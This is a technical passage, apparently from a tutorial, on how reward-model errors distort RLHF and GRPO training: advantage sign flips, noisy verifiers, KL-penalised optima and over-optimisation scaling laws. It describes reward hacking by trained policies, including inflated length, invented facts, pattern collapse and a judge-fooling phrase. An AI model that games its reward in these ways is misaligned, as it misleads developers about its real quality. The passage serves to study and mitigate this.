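where $g$ is the gradient of the true reward. The second term is the gradient of the policy's average reward error, so the update pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates. Timor and colleagues show that the expected squared distance between the estimate and $g$ is the variance of one sample divided by $K$, plus the squared length of this second term. Sampling more responses shrinks only the first part. With a very large batch, the policy follows the wrong gradient precisely.

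Reward errors can distort a policy update even if they average to zero across responses. Suppose a policy gives two responses equal probability, and the reward model overrates one by 0.5 and underrates the other by 0.5. The average error is zero, but every update shifts probability towards the overrated response. An error shared by both responses would cancel out, so the harm comes from differences in error between responses to the same prompt.

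Long responses rarely recur word for word, but similar responses get similar errors because a reward model computes its score from features such as length and style. These errors therefore don't average out as random noise would. The policy generalises in the same way, so an update that makes one long, flattering answer more likely also tends to raise the probability of others like it.

### One wrong score among four responses

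A small example shows how a reward error on one response affects the update for others. The policy samples four responses to one prompt, with true rewards of 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The reward model scores the first three correctly but overrates the last by 1.5. The update uses the mean of the four scores as its baseline, as in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO with no value model.

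| Response | True reward | Correct advantage | Score | Advantage from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.375 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.125 |
| Third | 0.0 | −0.25 | 0.0 | −0.625 |
| Worst | −0.5 | −0.75 | 1.0 | 0.375 |

The error raises the mean from 0.25 to 0.625. The update now reinforces the worst response as strongly as the best and makes the second-best response less likely, even though the reward model scored the second-best correctly. In general, an error $e$ on one of $K$ responses raises that response's advantage by $e(1 - 1/K)$ and lowers every other advantage by $e/K$. In a group of eight, the same error would lower the other advantages by only 0.19 each. In this group of four, any error above 1 flips the signs of the advantages of both the worst and the second-best response.

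This update still improves the policy, but only slightly. Suppose the four responses are the only possible ones, each has a probability of 25%, and training can adjust each one separately. For a small step, the gain in true reward is then proportional to the sum, over the four responses, of the correct advantage times the advantage the update uses. That sum is 1.25 without the error and 0.125 with it, so the update achieves a tenth of the intended gain. An error of 1.67 would reduce the gain to zero, and a larger one would lower the true reward.

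### When a value model supplies the baseline

In PPO, the baseline is the value model's prediction, which does not depend on the other responses in the batch. If the value model predicts the true mean of 0.25, the four advantages are 0.75, 0.25, −0.25 and 0.75. The update still reinforces the worst response, twice as strongly as with the group mean, but the other three advantages stay correct.

This protection is temporary because the value model trains on the same scores. If the policy keeps producing these four responses equally often, the prediction moves towards 0.625 and the advantages approach those in the table. The value model also generalises between prompts, so the inflated prediction can lower advantages on similar prompts where the reward model made no error.

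PPO also computes a separate advantage for each token. With GAE and $\gamma = 1$, an error $e$ in the final score changes the advantage of a token $n$ positions before the end by $\lambda^n e$. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the last token receives the full error and a token 50 positions earlier receives about 8% of it. At $\lambda = 1$, every token receives the full error.

An error can therefore flip the sign of the advantage for some tokens of a response and not for others. The four-token summary that scored 4.50 in the earlier example had advantages of 1.28, 1.15, 1.63 and 0.50. If the reward model had overrated it by 1.4, the correct advantages would have been 0.08, −0.11, 0.30 and −0.90. PPO would have wrongly reinforced the second and fourth tokens, and reinforced the first and third far too strongly.

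PPO's clip limits the size of an update based on a wrong reward but does not correct its direction, because the clip applies in the same way whether or not a token deserved reinforcement.

### How small an error flips a sign

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the assumption that flipped advantage signs often cause over-optimisation. Their argument considers one response's contribution to the gradient on its own. After a small step of size $\alpha$, the response's log probability changes by about

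$$\alpha\, A_j\, \|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)\|^2.$$

The squared length cannot be negative, so the sign of the advantage $A_j$ determines whether the response becomes more or less likely. In a real batch this holds only approximately, because updates for other responses change the same parameters.

Ono and colleagues then ask how much the reward model would have to change before the sign flipped. They too treat the score as a weighted sum of features, and they allow only the weights $w$ in the last layer to change. With the group mean as baseline, the advantage is $A_j = w^\top(\phi_j - \bar\phi)$, where $\phi_j$ contains the response's features and $\bar\phi$ the group's average features. If the weights change by a vector of length $\epsilon$, the advantage changes by at most $\epsilon\,\|\phi_j - \bar\phi\|$. The smallest change that can bring it to zero is therefore

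$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|\phi_j - \bar\phi\|}.$$

Ono and colleagues call this the certified sign-preservation radius. For example, if two responses both have an advantage of 0.375 but are at distances of 1 and 5 from the group's average features, their radii are 0.375 and 0.075. An advantage's sign is easy to flip if the advantage is small or the response is unusual for its group.

If the baseline does not depend on the reward model's weights, the denominator becomes $\|\phi_j\|$, because a change in the weights affects the response's reward but not the baseline, so none of it cancels. PPO needs a separate, approximate radius for each token. Ono and colleagues derive these variants but run their experiments with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

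The radius measures how easily a sign could flip, not whether the sign is right. A reward model that has firmly learned to overrate long answers may give them large radii. To test how informative the radius is, Ono and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter model to generate eight summaries for each of 500 Reddit posts. They then made random changes to the whole reward model, not just its last layer. Summaries with larger radii kept their signs more often (rank correlation 0.72). Their signs also agreed more often with those from an 8-billion-parameter reward model that stood in for the true reward.

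In a related check on summaries sampled during training, Ono and colleagues grouped responses by the weight that their training method derives from the radius. The size of the advantage varied strongly between these groups, while the distance from the average features changed little. So in practice the radius mostly identifies responses whose advantage is close to zero, and how well it detects a bad response with a large positive advantage is less clear.

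A developer who still has the reward model's training comparisons can estimate the probability that an advantage has the wrong sign. Ono and colleagues give a formula that uses nearly the same standard error as the one for score gaps, with $\phi_j - \bar\phi$ as the difference in features. If that standard error is 0.46, an advantage of 0.25 has a 29% chance of having the wrong sign, and an advantage of 0.75 has a 5% chance. These figures cover only sampling error, not any bias the annotators shared.

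Ono and colleagues also found that the share of advantage signs that disagreed with those from the larger reward model grew over ordinary training.

### Rewards that are only right or wrong

Mathematics and programming tasks often use a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and the checker can make two kinds of mistake. It accepts a wrong response with probability $\rho^+$, the false-positive rate, and rejects a correct one with probability $\rho^-$, the false-negative rate. A correct response then earns $1 - \rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The difference between them, which was 1 without mistakes, is now

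$$1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that the expected Dr. GRPO gradient is multiplied by exactly this factor. If both rates are 10%, the expected gradient keeps its direction and 80% of its size. If the two rates add up to 100%, it is zero, and above 100% it reverses direction.

Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards for the prompt, which the mistakes change too. Let $p$ be the policy's success rate on the prompt. The share of responses that earn a reward is $\mu = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,p$, and the gradient shrinks by

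$$(1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{\mu(1-\mu)}}.$$

With 10% errors of each kind, this leaves 80% of the signal at a success rate of 50%, about 62% at 10%, and only 26% at 1%. Because the two error rates are equal, the losses at 90% and 99% are the same as at 10% and 1%. Very hard and very easy prompts lose the most because nearly all their responses deserve the same reward, so mistakes cause much of the variation in rewards. For example, at a success rate of 10%, correct responses that earn a reward make up 9% of all responses, and so do wrong responses that earn one, which means half of the rewarded responses are wrong.

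Mistakes can also produce updates where there should be none. If all five responses in a group are wrong, a perfect checker gives them equal rewards and the group contributes nothing to the update. A checker with a 10% false-positive rate has a 41% chance of rewarding at least one of the five. If it rewards exactly one, GRPO gives that response an advantage of 2, which strongly reinforces a wrong answer. These effects cancel on average only if every wrong answer is equally likely to be rewarded by mistake.

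El Mansouri and colleagues tested this by training small models with Dr. GRPO on grade-school math problems (GSM8K) while randomly flipping correct rewards. The table shows test accuracy after training. Each result comes from a single run.

| False positives / false negatives | Signal left | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | Llama 3.2, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 74.3% | 65.7% |
| 5% / 15% | 80% | 71.1% | 60.1% |
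| 10% / 20% | 70% | 69.4% | 59.8% |
| 20% / 30% | 50% | 65.9% | 53.0% |
| 30% / 40% | 30% | 62.2% | 50.2% |
| 40% / 50% | 10% | 48.4% | 35.0% |

Accuracy fell steadily as the signal shrank, but much more in some models than in others. On the harder MATH problems, flip rates of 30% and 40% cut the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 52.2% to 24.9%, while a 3-billion-parameter Llama model stayed at about 52.6%.

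In shorter runs with the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, a PPO-style clip raised accuracy by 6 to 7 points at each of three noise levels, but accuracy with the clip still fell from 57.0% at the lowest level to 48.5% at the highest. None of these runs used fully correct rewards, so the clip may help training in general rather than specifically reduce the effect of wrong rewards.

Real reward models can make mistakes about as often as in the harsher of these tests. El Mansouri and colleagues converted the scores of three open reward models to binary rewards, counting positive scores as 1 and negative scores as 0.

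| Reward model and task | False positives | False negatives | Signal left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B, mathematics | 2% | 39% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (RLHFlow), mathematics | 22% | 32% | 46% |
| RM-Mistral-7B, code | 53% | 23% | 24% |

The wrong answers in this test were correct ones with changed numbers or added bugs, so the rates may differ for a policy's own mistakes. The rates could also be quite different with a cut-off other than zero, because the level of a score is arbitrary in a reward model trained only on comparisons.

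### What the theorems on binary rewards assume

El Mansouri and colleagues also prove two results about repeated updates. The policy's success rate always stays above that of the reference policy, even with a faulty checker, but training settles at a lower success rate than it would with correct rewards. Both follow from a formula for the success rate after each round,

$$p_{k} = \left[1 + \frac{1-p_{\text{ref}}}{p_{\text{ref}}}\exp\left(-\frac{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}{\beta\sqrt{\mu_{k-1}(1-\mu_{k-1})+\varepsilon}}\right)\right]^{-1},$$

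where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy's success rate, $\mu_{k-1}$ is the share of responses that earned a reward in the previous round, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The exponential is below 1 whenever the two error rates add up to less than 100%, which puts $p_k$ above $p_{\text{ref}}$. Mistakes make the exponential larger and so lower $p_k$.

The formula makes the strong assumption that each round finds the exact optimum of the GRPO objective with its KL penalty, among all possible policies and with exact averages instead of samples. The first result guarantees only that the policy beats the reference policy, so the success rate may still fall from one round to the next. A separate theorem rules out such a fall, but only if training maximises a particular lower bound on the improvement. El Mansouri and colleagues acknowledge that practical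 training does not do this.

The result about the end point compares runs with the same $\beta$. In Dr. GRPO, keeping 80% of the signal has the same effect on the optimal policy as raising $\beta$ by 25%, so a developer could restore the original optimum by lowering $\beta$. If the formula has several fixed points, the result holds between corresponding ones, such as the lowest fixed point in each run.

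The predicted difference between the end points is also tiny at the $\beta$ of 0.01 used in the experiments. For a prompt with a reference success rate of 10%, the formula predicts a success rate above 99.99% even with error rates of 40% and 50%. It therefore cannot explain why Qwen3's accuracy fell from 74.3% to 48.4% at those rates. The drop more likely comes from factors the formula leaves out, such as the limited number of noisy updates, groups of only five responses, and test problems that differ from the training problems.

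Both theorems, like the shrinkage factor, also require mistakes to depend only on the prompt and on whether the response is correct. El Mansouri and colleagues mention a counterexample in which language models acting as judges sometimes accept a wrong solution because it contains a phrase such as "Let's solve this step by step." Suppose 10% of a policy's wrong answers contain such a phrase and the judge accepts exactly those wrong answers. The false-positive rate is 10%, the same as for a judge that accepts 10% of wrong answers at random, but now the policy can earn a reward on every prompt by learning to write the phrase.

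## How do reward errors grow over a training run?

Each update moves the policy only slightly towards responses that the reward model overrates. But a run contains thousands of updates, all using the same frozen reward model, so its errors keep pushing the policy in the same direction. The KL-penalised objective determines where the policy would end up if training continued long enough.

### The policy that maximises the objective

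For a single prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[\,r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

The formula for the best policy given earlier, written out in full, is

$$\pi^{*}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big),$$

where dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof starts by taking logarithms, which gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this for $r(y)$ cancels the reference policy and leaves

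$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*}).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is zero if $\pi$ equals $\pi^{*}$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^{*}$ is the only maximum.

Now write the score as the true reward plus an error, $r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + e(y)$. Under the optimal policy, the odds between two responses are

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(y_1)}{\pi^{*}(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y_1)-r_{\text{true}}(y_2)}{\beta}\right)\exp\!\left(\frac{e(y_1)-e(y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

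If the reward model overrates one of two responses by $e$ and scores the other correctly, the error multiplies the odds of the overrated response over the other by $\exp(e/\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.05$, an error of 0.5 multiplies these odds by $\exp(10)$, or about 22,000.

Suppose the reference policy writes a certain kind of response once in 10,000 times, and the reward model overrates it by 0.5. If all responses are equally good and the KL coefficient is 0.05, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward writes the overrated kind 69% of the time. The KL penalty does little to prevent this because it grows only with the logarithm of the change in probability. The shift produces a KL divergence of 5.7 nats (natural-log units), which deducts 0.29 from the reward, while the average reward model score rises by 0.34.

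### Why real runs stop short

PPO can only reinforce responses that it samples. In a run by Huang and colleagues, the policy wrote a million responses to about 117,000 different prompts, or roughly nine per prompt. It would probably never write a response with a 1-in-10,000 chance on a given prompt, although it can learn the same behavior from other prompts. PPO's clipping also limits how far each update can move the policy, and the learning rate fell steadily over the run.

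The optimal policy can be very far from the reference policy. If the reference policy's scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the optimal policy's average score is $s^2/\beta$ higher, and its KL divergence from the reference is $s^2/(2\beta^2)$. With $s = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the average score rises by 20 points and the KL divergence is 200 nats. No real reward model has normally distributed scores 20 standard deviations out, so these figures are not predictions, but they suggest that a KL penalty of this size still lets a policy move far from the reference.

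The length of the run therefore matters as well as $\beta$. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy under several penalties and used a larger reward model to stand in for the true reward. At any given distance from the policy's starting point, the true reward was the same whatever the penalty, although penalised runs scored higher on the reward model used in training. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, much like stopping the run early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to PPO's other settings.

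Stopping early keeps errors from growing as large as the formula for the optimum implies, but it gives up some real improvement. The reward curve cannot show when to stop, because it keeps rising after the true reward has peaked.

### Drift away from the comparison data

The formula for the optimum takes each response's reward error as given. But during a run, the policy keeps producing new kinds of responses, and the reward model's errors on these tend to be larger.

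A response can get a high score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so high-scoring responses include more than their share of overrated ones. PPO makes the policy more likely to produce high-scoring responses and others like them. Over time, the policy's responses look less and less like the ones annotators compared, so those comparisons provide little information about how to score them. The reward model will overrate some of them even more, and the next updates will make those more likely.

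When the reward model scores a new kind of response too high, the policy writes more responses of that kind. Underrated responses don't offset this, because the policy stops writing them and the mistake has no further effect on what it writes. PPO collects no new human labels, so nothing in the run corrects either mistake.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that policy drift can do harm even with unlimited comparisons. Training on responses from the starting policy finds the reward model that best fits those responses. Once the policy has moved, a different reward model would usually fit its new responses better, and more comparisons of the old responses cannot identify that model. The estimated policy gradient is then generally wrong. This argument assumes that no setting of the reward model's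 weights reproduces human judgement exactly. If one did, unlimited comparisons could find it, and drift would matter only because real datasets are limited.

Ackermann and colleagues illustrate the problem with a policy that picks points on a plane. The true reward has many peaks, but the reward model has only four hidden units. The reward model ranked the starting policy's points well, but its accuracy on the points the policy picked dropped quickly during training. The true reward rose at first and then fell.

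Their evidence from language models is less direct. They trained 1-billion-parameter policies to summarise Reddit posts, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement. Ordinary PPO produced summaries that beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. This rose to 73.6% when they retrained the reward model during the run on the same comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy was likely to write.

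Drift probably explains only part of that gain, because the method also moved the reference policy closer to the current one. In a comparison with one seed, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%. Ackermann and colleagues also flattened the weights so strongly that a pair a million times less likely under the new policy still counted almost 99% as much. The experiment therefore does not show how much better a reward model fitted closely to the current policy would have done.

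In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the same loop mathematically. They prove that a step which raises the policy's expected score also raises the reward model's training loss on the policy's responses, as long as the KL penalty does not dominate. But the proof assumes that optimising the policy exposes the reward model's errors, which is much of what needs explaining. They also updated a reward model on the policy's own responses, which raised its average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%. Those benchmarks use fixed sets of responses, so this gain does not measure how inaccurate the original reward model had become on the policy's latest responses.

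### Over-optimisation curves

Measuring the true reward throughout a run would require many human judgements. Gao and colleagues avoided this by defining true reward as the score from the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model, which they call the gold reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, optimised policies against the proxies, and measured the gold score during optimisation.

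They used PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-$n$ involves no training, but its responses still have a KL divergence from the starting policy of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}000$.

Gao and colleagues measured distance as $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$ and found a simple curve that fits each method. In the table, $a$ and $c$ are fitted constants that differ between methods, and the starting policy has an average gold score of zero.

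| | Best-of-$n$ | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score at distance $d$ | $d\,(a - c\,d)$ | $d\,(a - c\log d)$ |
| Distance at the peak | $a/(2c)$ | $\exp(a/c - 1)$ |
| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

The last two rows follow from the formulas. For PPO, the KL divergence at which the gold score peaks depends strongly on $c$. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $c = 0.4$, the gold score peaks at 1.8 when the divergence is 20 nats. Lowering $c$ to 0.3 raises the peak to 3.1 and moves it to 106 nats.

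The evidence for the best-of-$n$ curve is stronger than for the PPO curve. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. They chose the PPO curve after seeing all the data, and it cannot hold at the very start of training, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies delayed and reduced over-optimisation. In the PPO runs, $a$ was nearly the same for every proxy size, while $c$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. By contrast, a 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

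More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating the same data did not help. Guessing gives a validation loss of 0.693, and a proxy trained for four passes over 2,000 comparisons had a loss of 0.684, while one trained for a single pass over 8,000 reached 0.655.

PPO used far more KL than best-of-$n$ to reach the same gold score, so the same KL does not represent the same amount of optimisation in the two methods. Their gold scores looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score instead of KL, and PPO's reached a higher peak.

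### Why the true reward falls instead of levelling off

Selecting for overrated responses is not enough to make the true reward fall. Suppose the true reward $X$ and the error $Z$ are independent and normally distributed, both with mean zero. Among responses with score $s$, the average true reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}.$$

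If the two variances are equal, the true reward keeps rising with the reward model's score, but only half as fast.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall instead happens mostly because the relation between score and quality weakens outside the proxy's training data. The learned preference for length is an example, because a policy can lengthen its answers indefinitely. On this account, $c$ drops for larger proxies because they score unfamiliar responses more accurately.

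The gold model in these experiments is correct by definition, so they cannot capture cases where labellers choose the wrong response. Lambert's *Over Optimization* describes a 2022 test by Bai and colleagues that used human comparisons. They split their data in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one of the models. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that model stopped carrying over to the other. The problem is therefore not limited to synthetic labels, though this test also misses any errors that both halves of the data share.

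### What later work changed

The PPO curve also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to these methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well, so the results do not favor Gao and colleagues' formula over that alternative.

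Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They consider a simplified world in which every response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a policy learns about these rewards only from $M$ comparisons. If a share $p$ of all responses is relevant to any one prompt, no policy within a KL budget of $K$ can gain more than

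$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first limit comes from the budget, since a policy that stays within $K$ nats of one that ignores the rewards can raise its average reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The second comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$.

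A KL budget much larger than $\log(pM)$ therefore brings no further benefit, and doubling the number of comparisons raises this threshold by only 0.69 nats. The theorem can explain why gains stop but not why they reverse, because it limits only what the best possible policy could achieve.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model to train proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons ($M$). They found the highest true reward that each proxy could deliver. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for a line in $\log M$ and 57.1% for a line in $M$. The square root fit better than $\log M$ for the larger proxies. The full 500-fold increase in data raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

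Aouad and colleagues used best-of-$n$ with up to 8,192 responses, and a reweighting of the same responses that imitates the KL-penalised optimum, instead of training policies. PPO uses KL much less efficiently, so their rule does not directly give a KL budget for a PPO run. It does suggest that collecting more comparisons of the same kind reduces over-optimisation only slowly.

### Heavy-tailed errors

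The KL penalty can fail completely if extreme errors are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential, or formally if

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} \exp(tx)\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad\text{for every } t > 0.$$

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. The penalised objective then has no maximum for any $\beta$, and the sum $Z$ in the formula for the optimum is infinite.

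The proof constructs such a policy by choosing a threshold $t$ and moving a share $10/t$ of the probability onto responses that score above $t$. Since $(10/t) \times t = 10$, the average score rises by about 10 or more. The table shows the resulting KL divergence from the reference policy for a heavy tail, where the reference policy's responses score above $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, and for an exponential tail, where the probability is $\exp(-t)$.

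| Threshold $t$ | Share of responses above it after the change | KL, heavy tail | KL, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can very rarely write an extremely overrated response and incur almost no penalty. If the heavy tail comes from errors and the true reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference policy performs no better than the reference. With a normal distribution, which has an even lighter tail, the penalty rises as $t$ grows.

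Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the optimal policy's true reward grow without bound.

Two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, appeared light-tailed in tests. The 7-billion-parameter model's scores for 16,000 chat responses looked roughly normal. An automated search for token sequences with extreme scores found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model had almost no chance of writing it. Using that sequence 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02. A stronger search might have found worse cases, however, and the distribution of scores is only indirect evidence about errors.

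If light-tailed, independent errors are harmless, they can't explain the falling curves of Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues think the curves fall because errors depend on the true reward. Suppose a reward model makes large errors that average zero on responses with true rewards between −1 and 1, and scores all other responses correctly. The highest scores then go almost entirely to responses in that range that the model overestimates. As a developer selects more strictly on the score, the average true reward therefore approaches a value no higher than 1.

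The theorem about heavy tails shows that some bad policies have high scores and low KL, but it doesn't show that PPO will find them. KL was high in the failed runs described below.

### Failure in two sets of runs

The two failed 1-billion-parameter runs of Huang and colleagues ended at KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats from the reference policy. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so a typical token was at least 2.6 times as likely under the policy as under the reference policy in the first run, and at least 5 times as likely in the second. At $\beta = 0.05$, the KL penalty subtracted 2.5 and 4.25 points from the reward, which was less than the policies gained in reward model score.

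One of the resulting summaries began "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". The annotators had almost certainly never compared text like this, so the reward model hadn't been trained to score it low. Such unusual text did increase the KL penalty, but at that $\beta$ the penalty was too small to matter.

The pattern collapse that Zheng and colleagues saw in their 7-billion-parameter runs was less obvious, because the reward and the training loss looked healthy. The policy had settled into patterns that earned unusually high scores, and its reward distribution developed a long tail as training went on. This tail is in the rewards for the trained policy's responses, whereas the theorem of Kwa and colleagues concerns the reference policy's responses.

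Three other measurements did reveal the problem:

- The KL divergence from the reference policy changed markedly when the reward and human judgements came apart.
- Responses became longer across the board.
- Perplexity, which measures how uncertain the policy is about its next token, fell, because the policy had become very sure of its few patterns.

The longer responses fit a known weakness of the reward model. Zheng and colleagues examined the Chinese test pairs where its scores conflicted most with annotators' choices. In every such pair, the higher score went to a notably longer response, which often contained invented facts. Response length and perplexity also changed in the same way early in training under every PPO variant they tried, which they take as a possible sign of bias in the reward model.

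None of these measurements uses the reward model's score, so they can reveal a problem even when that score is inflated. But no fixed threshold separates good runs from bad ones. A successful run also moves away from the reference policy, and in experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL divergence at which quality peaked depended on the reward model's size. Zheng and colleagues found their warning signs by comparing good and bad runs. A developer with a new reward model would have to do the same, or have people judge samples from the policy during training.

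## Why can a more accurate reward model train a worse policy?

Developers usually compare reward models by accuracy, the share of response pairs that the model ranks in the same order as the true reward. Accuracy ignores the size of score gaps, so scoring the better response higher by 0.001 counts the same as scoring it higher by 3. Accuracy also depends on which responses make up the pairs. A benchmark uses a fixed set of responses, often from many language models, whereas during PPO the reward model scores only what the current policy writes.

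Reward variance reflects both of these. For a prompt $x$, it is the spread of scores across the policy's own responses, which equals half the average squared gap between two of them:

$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

Reward variance is high when the reward model gives very different scores to the responses the policy is likely to write, whether or not it ranks them correctly.

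### A perfect ranking with tiny gaps

Suppose a policy gives each of four responses a probability of 25%. One reward model ranks them perfectly but with tiny gaps between their rewards, and another ranks only half of the six pairs correctly but with wide gaps.

| Response | True reward | Narrow-gap score | Wide-gap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.0 | 0.03 | 1.0 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.02 | −0.5 |
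| Third | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.0 |
| Worst | −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.5 |
| **Accuracy** | | 100% | 50% |
| **Reward variance** | | 0.000125 | 0.3125 |

As before, the gain in true reward from a small step is proportional to the sum of each correct advantage times the advantage the update uses. That sum is 0.025 for the narrow-gap model and 0.25 for the wide-gap model, so the wide-gap model improves the policy ten times as fast even though it is less accurate.

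Because of the KL penalty, the difference remains even between the optimal policies. With $\beta = 0.05$, the optimal policy under the narrow-gap model has an average true reward of only 0.37, up from 0.25 at the start, while the optimal policy under the wide-gap model has an average of almost 1.

The wide-gap model does well here because it gives the best response the top score. If it swapped its scores for the best and worst responses, the sum would be −0.5 and each step would lower the true reward. Wide gaps speed up training whether it raises or lowers the true reward.

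### The flat objective

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that low reward variance slows training regardless of accuracy. They scale all rewards to lie between −1 and 1 and consider the time $t_u$ that training needs to raise the average reward on a prompt by $u$. Their bound is

$$t_u \;\ge\; \frac{\min\{1-e^{-u/9},\; 1-e^{-7/(3\beta)}\}}{8L^2J^2}\; V^{-1/3},$$

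where $V$ is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts, and $L$ is the maximum response length. $J$ measures how strongly the network's outputs can respond to a change in its parameters. The bound applies both to the reward model's score and to the true reward. If the variance is 1,000 times lower, which means gaps about 32 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer.

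The reason is easiest to see in a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number $\theta_y$ for every possible response and converts these numbers into probabilities. The slope of the average score with respect to one of them is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y\mid x)\,\big(r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}[r]\big).$$

If every likely response scores close to the average, all these slopes are close to zero and the objective is nearly flat around the starting policy. An unlikely response with an extreme score adds little slope, because the slope is proportional to the response's probability. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training starts.

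A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward, while another that ranks nearly every pair wrongly can raise it much faster. The slow model's scores all lie in a narrow band. The fast model gives the top score to a single very good response and scores all the others close together in the wrong order. Training with the fast model takes time at most proportional to $1/p$, where $p$ is the policy's initial probability of writing the good response.

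This theorem shows that accurate reward models can have low variance, not that they tend to. Razin and colleagues point out that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly.

The best reward model provably depends on the starting policy. A reward model that gives a high score to only one response works well for a policy that often writes that response, but gives a nearly flat objective to a policy that almost never does.

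All these results assume infinitely small steps and exact gradients, averaged over every possible response. The bound on $t_u$ holds for ordinary language models that generate one token at a time, but the comparisons between reward models hold only for tabular policies, which cannot generalise from one response to another. The analysis also leaves out PPO's clipping and value model.

### Why multiplying the scores is not a cure

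With exact gradients, multiplying the scores by 50 would fix the narrow-gap model. The scores would become 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 and 0, which is the true reward plus a constant.

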